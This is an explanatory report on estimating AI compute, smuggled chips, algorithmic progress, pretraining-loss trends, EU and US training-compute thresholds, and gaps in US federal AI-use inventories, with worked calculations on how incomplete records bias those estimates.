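Epoch AI now estimates the world's total AI compute mainly from sales, using the financial accounts of a few chip designers, so it can count hardware that its owners never announce. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides revenue from AI chips by an average price. If AMD earns $1 billion from a chip that sells for $10,000–15,000, it has sold about 67,000 to 100,000 of them. For Google, Epoch estimates what the company pays its supplier Broadcom and what each TPU costs. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates.

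In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A later Epoch AI analysis estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to install. The number in operation is the right one to compare with a list of clusters, because chips that haven't been installed yet don't show that the list is missing clusters.

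These totals allow a rough check of the 10–20% coverage estimate. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, about 8 million H100-equivalents were running in March 2025, half as many as at the end of the year. The list had a little over 1 million, or about 13%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Nine smaller Chinese makers that it leaves out have sold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's figures. That's 1% of the world total but about 11% of the compute inside China, so omitting them is reasonable when estimating the world's compute but not when estimating China's.

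The series starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Anyone who adds up all the makers' figures from 2022 will count Google's entry into the data as growth. Growth rates calculated from 2024 onward avoid this problem.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have scrapped, but this has a limited effect on its total because the stock is growing quickly. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year was 16% of its present size two years ago, so scrapping everything older than that would lower the total by 16%. Most of Epoch AI's estimates are already uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

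Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to its companion database of chip owners. Some of Oracle's chips had been counted again in the "Other" category, which raised the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Like the scrapped chips, the double-counted chips were well within the error range for the world total, but they were a larger proportion of "Other".

The ownership data, unlike the cluster list, can show companies' shares of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a combined 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

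### Records of individual data centres

For its newer database of large data centres, Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available at the time. The sites listed with its analysis of the largest data centres add up to about 3.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is roughly 24% of the 16 million then in operation, which is better coverage than the old list's but still low.

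The table also has a row called "TEST for cooling quantities", which was presumably left in by mistake. It has the same capacities and dates as Google's Omaha site, so adding up every row counts that site twice.

The data-centre and sales estimates are not fully independent. Because there was little evidence on Amazon's own Trainium chips, You and colleagues started from two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1.3 million of the chips. They judged that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips in use and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a range of 2 to 3 million. Agreement between the two databases on Amazon's chips therefore doesn't confirm either estimate.

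Records of Chinese sites remain sparse. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Inner Mongolia, and the data-centre table lists 130,000 at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei. Together, the two sites have about 12% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is in China.

Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not the total capacity of two countries, and a country could have many medium-sized sites without a giant one. Horinger is also the smaller of these two Chinese sites.

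### Why the largest site and the total grow at different rates

Several published growth rates for AI compute look interchangeable because they have the same doubling times:

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of clusters that entered the top ten | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
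| Compute sold per quarter, estimated in January 2026 | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute sold per quarter, estimated in October 2026 | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the 2022–2026 sales figure. The later figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that growth was about sixfold in 2023. The slower rate since 2024 is compatible with the earlier average because that average includes the 2023 surge.

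The size of the largest site depends on how many chips one owner puts in one place, while the world total also depends on how many sites there are. Suppose the world has ten sites with 100,000 chips each. If owners build fifteen more of the same size, the total grows 2.5-fold and the largest site stays the same size. If one owner instead expands its site to 400,000 chips and nobody else builds anything, the largest site grows fourfold and the total grows only 1.3-fold.

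Projecting total compute from the largest site's growth rate would overstate the total. The largest site had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 3% of the operating total. If it continued to grow 3.3-fold a year and the total 2.5-fold, its share would reach about 9% after four years. A projection that applied the site's growth rate to the total would by then be three times too high.

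Quarterly sales can grow at a different rate from the total stock, because the stock is the sum of past sales. If annual sales jump from 1 unit to 6 and then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 and 37.5, the stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. In the last two years the stock grows 3.1-fold and 2.7-fold, faster than sales, because it was still small relative to new sales after the initial jump.

### Estimating the smuggled chips

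Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there. Nvidia has already counted these chips as sales, so failing to count them in China makes the estimate of China's share too low but doesn't lower the world total.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave a quantity offered about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. The estimate could also count some chips more than once, because several brokers may offer the same chips, just as developers file several requests for one data centre.

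Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. The first started from indictments and news investigations, which alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing in 2024 and 2025. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold.

A simplified version of the calculation from known cases is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling detected

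If half the alleged chips arrived and investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, the smuggled total would be 282,000 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 564,000. Epoch AI's fuller simulation gives about 530,000. The detection rate is a coverage estimate, and the evidence for it is weak. Epoch AI's 25% figure has a 90% range of 10–80% and is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The simplified calculation gives 1.4 million at 10% detection and 176,000 at 80%.

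Estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, overlap widely:

| Estimate | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from known cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

Epoch AI's combined range is narrower because its simulation averages random draws from the two methods. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the methods' errors are independent, and both methods use five of the same cases as evidence. ChinaTalk's agreement isn't independent support either, since ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method.

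Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The largest indictment involved $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap between the two records would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, but some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and some may already be among the known cases.

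C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also found diverted chips in government records. It says its count is almost certainly too low, because it searched only six months of records and included only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk put smuggled chips together with the other sources:

| Source of China's compute | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
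|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users can rent | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk describes the total as a 90% range, but its two ends are almost exactly the sum of the four low estimates and the sum of the four high ones, which makes it closer to a worst-case bound. If the four errors were independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

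China's total, including chips it rents in other countries, is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it is 1.8 million, or 9%. This is close to the customs-based share of 10%, so most of the apparent disagreement is about whether to count the rented chips.

Estimated ranges for Chinese-made chips depend on which sources the compiler trusts. You et al. estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100-equivalents (range 450,000–620,000). They cite a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 chips (at most about 155,000 H100-equivalents) but set it aside because it may cover only chips made entirely within China. That is reasonable, but their range doesn't account for the chance that they are wrong to do so.

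A large hidden supply from Huawei is unlikely because the company is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

If the United States has about 70% of the 20 million chips, or 14 million, it leads the 1.8 million inside China by about 12 million. To close that gap, China would need to have 12 million unrecorded chips from other countries, or 6 million of the chips counted as American, since each of those would also reduce the US total. The top of Epoch AI's smuggling range is 1.6 million chips, about 450,000 of which are already in ChinaTalk's total, so the United States would still lead.

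The smuggled share of China's compute is still unknown. Epoch AI estimates that legal imports and domestic production total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of the compute inside China at the low end of Epoch's smuggling estimate, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end. Better evidence on how often smuggling is detected would narrow this range more than another count of known cases.

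## Estimating AI capability and progress when compute is only partly recorded

Even a complete count of the world's AI chips wouldn't show how much computing went into any one model, so researchers also estimate each model's **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They compare these figures with test scores to estimate how much of AI's progress comes from more computing and how much from better algorithms. Regulators use the figures to decide which models need extra oversight.

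The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure covers only **pretraining**, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token.

### What a training-compute figure leaves out

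After pretraining, developers use **reinforcement learning** (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The compute this takes, relative to pretraining, varies widely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that turning DeepSeek's V3 model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. For Grok 4, a commenter on the LessWrong page of a user called tdko reports that xAI spent similar amounts of compute on pretraining and RL. A pretraining figure would therefore cover about 95% of the compute for R1 but, if the commenter is right, only about 50% for Grok 4.

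Companies also run many experiments before training a model for release. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and experiments from its published cost for V3. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

Experiments improve a model by showing its developers which algorithms work, so an analyst can leave out the compute used in experiments when estimating how efficient today's algorithms are. The analyst needs to count it when estimating how fast algorithms would improve if companies stopped buying chips.

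Some training data also takes compute to produce. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a report that Anthropic finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model, and training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model is five times as large, producing a token takes 10 FLOP for every 6 used to train on it. Discarded drafts would add to the 10. Companies rarely publish the totals. DeepSeek put data creation for R1 at about 5,000 of 147,000 chip-hours, or 3%, but that share is a poor guide to the share at a company with a much larger generating model.

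Developers also buy training data from people, and no compute record would include that. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh, 2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the benchmark gains to billions of dollars spent on questions and worked answers from doctors and other experts.

A model uses compute each time it answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working first, so the same trained model can score low on a small budget and high on a large one. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested comparing growth in the cost of answering with growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. If task length doubles every six months and cost doubles every twelve, the cost per hour of work is falling, so a larger budget can't be the only reason for the gain.

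### How unrecorded computing becomes "better algorithms"

Suppose a model's score depends on recorded compute C, unrecorded compute U and the year, with logarithms to base 10:

score = β × log C + γ × log U + λ × year

Here λ is the number of points that better algorithms really add each year. An analyst who has no figures for U can fit only

score = b × log C + l × year

Suppose log U rises by δ₁ for each unit of log C in a given year, and by δ₂ each year at a given C. On average, the analyst will then find

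b = β + γδ₁ and l = λ + γδ₂

The terms with γ are the **omitted-variable bias**. If U grows over time, its effect ends up in l, which the analyst interprets as better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress is usually expressed as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year. In the fitted equation, that factor is 10^(l/b). In the cases below, a tenfold increase in recorded compute adds 10 points, a tenfold increase in unrecorded compute adds 5, and better algorithms add 3 a year.

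| What happens to unrecorded compute | b | l | Estimated yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | 10 | 3 | 2.0× |
| It grows tenfold a year, whatever the recorded amount | 10 | 8 | 6.3× |
| It grows tenfold a year and is also larger for models with more recorded compute (δ₁ = 0.4) | 12 | 8 | 4.6× |
| It is always the same multiple of recorded compute | 15 | 3 | 1.6× |

In the second row, the analyst reports a sixfold gain when algorithms have only doubled in efficiency. In the last row, 1.6 is the right factor for total compute, because multiplying all computing by ten does add 15 points. As with growth rates from any inventory, incomplete coverage distorts the estimate far less when it stays constant than when it changes.

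The RL figures give some idea of the size of the problem. If a developer's RL compute rises from 5% of pretraining compute to 100%, its total rises from 1.05 to 2 times the pretraining figure. An analyst who has only the pretraining figure misses this 1.9-fold increase. Spread over two years, that is about 1.4-fold a year, which would be a large part of the estimates of algorithmic progress below. This effect would be temporary, because RL adds to the bias only while it grows faster than pretraining. The calculation treats an operation used for RL as equivalent to one used for pretraining, and nobody outside the companies has good evidence for that.

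### Random errors in the compute figures

Outside estimates of compute would cause trouble even if they were right on average. When the horizontal positions on a graph are partly noise, the points spread out sideways and the fitted line becomes flatter. The slope shrinks by the factor

ρ = variance of true log compute / (variance of true log compute + variance of the errors)

If the regression also includes the year, these variances are variances among models released in the same year. This makes the problem worse, because much of the variation in compute comes from growth over time.

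Suppose true log compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 among models from the same year, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Then ρ = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. In the example above, the analyst would find 8 points instead of 10 for a tenfold increase in compute.

The missing effect doesn't disappear. Compute tends to grow over time, so the year picks up part of it:

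l = λ + β × (1 − ρ) × yearly growth of log compute

If compute quadruples each year, its base-10 logarithm grows by 0.6 a year. The year's coefficient is then 3 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.2, and the estimated efficiency gain is 10^(4.2/8), or about 3.4-fold a year instead of twofold, even though nothing is missing from the inventory.

An analyst who knows how large the errors are can correct the slope by dividing it by ρ. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the true amounts. If outsiders consistently overestimate one company's compute, ρ doesn't describe the error.

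### The robustness value

Analysts often suspect that an input is missing but have no data on it. *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) gives a way to calculate how strong such an input would have to be to reduce an estimated effect to zero. This threshold is a statistical measure similar to the break-even omission.

Take the coefficient on the year in the regression above. Two quantities describe the missing input:

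- a is the share of the variation in scores that it explains, after compute and year have explained what they can.
- b is the share of the variation in release dates that it explains, after compute has explained what it can. (This b is a share, unlike the slope above.)

The coefficient can fall to zero if

a × b / (1 − b) ≥ f², with f = |t| / √df

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. Setting a and b equal and solving gives the **robustness value**:

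RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For t = 4 and df = 100, f is 4/10 = 0.4 and f² is 0.16. Then

RV = ½(√(0.0256 + 0.64) − 0.16) = ½(0.816 − 0.16) ≈ 0.33

A missing input would have to explain about 33% of the remaining variation in both scores and dates to eliminate the effect. To make the effect statistically insignificant at the 5% level, it would have to explain only about 18% of that variation in both. This figure comes from replacing f with 0.4 − 1.98/√99 ≈ 0.2.

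The 33% describes how strong an omission must be, not how strong the real one is, so it doesn't prove that the estimate is sound. The omission also doesn't have to explain equal shares of the remaining variation in release dates and scores. Large-scale RL was rare before late 2024 and common afterwards, so it could plausibly explain half of the remaining variation in release dates, in which case it would need to explain only 16% of the remaining variation in scores. Confounders are often weaker in studies of people than in AI, where almost everything has been growing at once. The robustness value also doesn't account for random errors in the compute figures or for a nonlinear relationship.

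### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress. It uses more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction, from models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% range 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

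Ho and colleagues calculated compute from model size and training data, so their estimates don't include compute used for experiments. Leaving out RL compute hardly matters in their data, because the tests measure raw text prediction and the models mostly predate large-scale RL. Random errors in reported sizes and differences in how each team ran the tests are more likely to cause problems.

Earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing important innovations from small models one at a time. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten.

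They then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of 6,930-fold, most of it from that one switch. Over 11 years, the three totals look less far apart:

| Basis of the estimate | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|
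| Implied by the regression of Ho and colleagues | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| Small-scale experiments and literature | under 100× | under 1.5× |
| Experiments at several sizes, extrapolated | 6,930× | 2.2× |

Because Gundlach and colleagues trained the models themselves, they knew the compute exactly. But they had to extrapolate to the largest models, and an experiment on known innovations can't include improvements that companies keep secret. Their result also means there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. For example, a university training small models gained much less from the transformer than OpenAI did.

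Neither dataset covers 2024 to 2026, when developers expanded their use of RL and generated data. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, often far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Claude model just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, yet it's vastly more capable.

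Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability. But 机器之心 reports that he also says Anthropic still needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, generated data and RL. Dividing the gain in capability by the growth in training-run compute doesn't show how much of the result comes from those activities.

McCandlish also said that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude models. If their estimates are too high for recent models only, compute seems to have grown faster than it did, and too little of the improvement is credited to algorithms. An analyst using outside estimates could therefore be overstating algorithmic progress because of missing RL compute and understating it because of inflated pretraining figures, and the two errors may not cancel.

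### Two speed-ups and one possible cause

Some analysts leave out compute and examine only whether capability is growing faster. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

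Epoch AI points out that developers increased RL, the compute used for answers and the amount of written reasoning within the same few months, so it is hard to tell from the timing how much each contributed to the acceleration. One of its four measures, based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, and recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions.

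A second speed-up led to a sharper dispute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. It ruled out more computing power as the explanation. METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

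The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun that year, later offered a different explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models had sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's only speed-up, also twofold, came in late 2025 and could be the same effect of large-scale RL, arriving about a year later. If so, AI assistance with research isn't needed to explain the change. The faster progress at OpenAI also lasted, which weakens the argument that a one-time change in methods can't produce a lasting speed-up.

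METR's finding about compute doesn't settle this, because a company can expand RL by moving chips from pretraining without increasing its total compute. Monthly records of RL compute at both companies would be more useful. METR may have seen something similar for Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and Rodriguez notes that METR considers readers too dependent on its judgement. METR's access makes its estimate better evidence than an outsider's reading of benchmark scores, although nostalgebraist's explanation remains possible.

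### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, records how well its base models (models after pretraining but before RL) predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%. OpenAI says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

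*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speedup is about 4 to 10 times and that scores on the Capabilities Index didn't accelerate as much.

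The record is good evidence that OpenAI's base models started improving much faster at this task, but the sevenfold figure depends heavily on how little loss had fallen before. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built both on the same base model. A flat stretch like this can mean that the company released few new base models, even if its researchers were making steady progress. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.23 in four years, or 0.057 a year, and the recent rate is 2.7 times that average.

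gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use computing capacity that it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed to the design of the latest models. If so, some of the fall is a backlog clearing, and projecting 0.156 a year far into the future would be a mistake.

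OpenAI published no compute figures with the record, so nobody outside can separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains the usual relationship: loss falls as a power of compute. Allowing for a floor E that no model can get below, because some of the text is unpredictable, the formula is

loss − E = k × C^(−α)

If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the annual fall gets smaller. A faster fall therefore suggests faster growth in compute, better algorithms or data, or a change in the measurement, but the formula isn't enough to tell which.

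It can't even give a firm figure for the extra compute that the same algorithms would have needed, because OpenAI doesn't know the floor. With an illustrative α of 0.15, going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take the following:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed with unchanged algorithms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times as much |
| 0.5 | 20 times as much |
| 0.6 | 79 times as much |

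If OpenAI really used 20 times as much compute, algorithms and data got worse in the first case, contributed nothing in the middle case, and contributed a fourfold gain in the last. Even with a full compute record, this range would remain unless OpenAI also estimated the floor, for example by training models of several sizes with the same method.

Measurement problems could also affect the shape of the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 270 over 300 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 270 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00 per token, although the model predicts the file equally well. Such a change could have hidden progress in 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than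 it was. It couldn't produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The researcher Toby Ord also worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and the test set is small. But Microsoft has used the same test and tokenizer for its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that what the test measures isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't confirm when the acceleration began.

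Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on RL. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

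Anthropic's loss record, as 机器之心 reports it, shows a less dramatic change. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November 2026, an unreleased internal model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year, or about twice as fast. Without the internal models, the lowest loss is 0.237, and the fall since April is only about half as large. The record has no internal models from earlier years, so adding them at the end changes what the series covers. METR avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.

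### Legal thresholds as a test case

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Because the threshold applies to cumulative training compute, omitting a training stage from the total can change a model's legal status.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's training compute includes the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and generating training data that isn't publicly accessible. It doesn't include compute used to answer customers or to run experiments on other models, even if the developer learned from them. A developer may estimate the total from its hardware (chips × time × peak speed × the share of peak speed achieved) or from the model's size and data. The guidelines allow an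 overall error of 30% of the reported estimate.

The model from the start has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters also generated 2 trillion tokens of private training data for it. Generating that data would take 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the developer counts | Total, 10²⁴ FLOP | Range with a 30% error |
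|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6.3 | 4.4–8.2 |
| Pretraining and generated data | 7.9 | 5.5–10.3 |
| The same, plus RL at 5% of pretraining | 8.2 | 5.7–10.7 |
| The same, but with RL equal to pretraining | 14.2 | 9.9–18.5 |

The threshold is 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting only pretraining, the model seems safely below it, even with the full 30% error. If its developer used RL as heavily as xAI reportedly did for Grok 4, the model is over the threshold by 42%. The permitted error is meant for imprecise estimates of stages that the developer counts, and it's too small to make up for leaving out a large stage. A 30% error can't change whether a model is over the threshold if its reported total is below 7.7 × 10²⁴ or above 14.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between those figures, the developer needs a better estimate.

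An omission from one developer's compute total can also make another company appear to have duties that it doesn't have. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the modification takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the original developer reports 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cut-off would then be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the modification exceeds. But if the original developer's complete total is 14.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the correct cut-off is 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the modification falls below it.

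机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a higher threshold than Europe's, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law explicitly includes later fine-tuning and RL, so a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would reach California's threshold if later training added another 3 × 10²⁵, or 43%. That training wouldn't change the model's status in Europe, because its pretraining alone is seven times the European threshold.

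If McCandlish's figures include RL, his disclosure suggests that many of Anthropic's leading models fall below the American threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering that threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run. More complete records would show which side of a compute threshold a model is on, but capable models would still need less compute each year. The European law partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model above the threshold isn't one.

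## Using incomplete records of AI deployment and incidents

A training-compute threshold applies to a model regardless of how many people use it, so governments and companies need deployment and incident records to find out where AI systems are used and how often they cause harm. They use these records to measure adoption (such as how many public agencies use AI), estimate exposure (how many people or systems a fault in a given model could affect), and calculate incident rates (the number of incidents per unit of use).

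If a list of 100 AI systems leaves one out, the adoption figure is only about 1% too low, but an estimate of exposure based on the same list could be far too low if the missing system handles half the country's tax returns.

### Audits of the US federal inventories

A December 2020 executive order told US agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later made the lists a legal requirement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the lists for fiscal year 2022 in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Of 23 civilian agencies, 20 reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use they listed. The other 15 had these problems:

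| Problem | Agencies | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 lacked a life-cycle stage |
| Life-cycle stage not among the permitted answers | 9 | 151 |
| Research projects that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department alone |
| Duplicates | 4 | 8 had matching names and summaries |

The life-cycle stage separates planned uses from ones already running. Agencies marked 228 uses as in production, but another 497 entries had a missing or non-standard stage. The share of all uses in production was therefore between 18%, if none of those 497 were running, and 58%, if all of them were. That range is too wide to show whether most of the listed AI was in use, though answers such as "exploratory" suggest that the true share was nearer the low end.

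GAO checked listed entries against the rules, so an agency could get a perfect score without listing all its AI uses. The Small Business Administration was one of the three agencies that reported no AI, but FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 and published its first inventory in March 2026.

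### Old systems that look like growth

GAO looked for missing entries when it audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 126 active AI uses on the agency's internal list in June 2025, compared with 10 that the IRS had reported in August 2022. The newer list still omitted several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases.

The IRS's recorded AI uses grew nearly thirteenfold, but 43 uses that began before August 2022 didn't appear on its internal list until 2023 or later. The IRS therefore had at least 43 uses in August 2022, or 53 if none of the original ten are among them. Growth from that corrected baseline is between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold. Even this may be too high, because the 2022 figure still omits projects that ended before anybody listed them.

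The IRS can withhold sensitive uses and some research from its public list of AI uses. In late 2024 it published 49 of the 107 uses on its internal list (46%). In June 2025, 61 of 126 were publishable (48%). Because that share changed little, the public list is a reasonable guide to how fast the internal list is growing. But someone using it to find which tax systems depend on a faulty model would miss more than half the entries, including the most sensitive.

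### What changed from 2024 to 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that listed AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282 and account for almost half of the increase. Much of the generative AI increase is probably real growth in use, since agencies can't have had many such tools unlisted for years.

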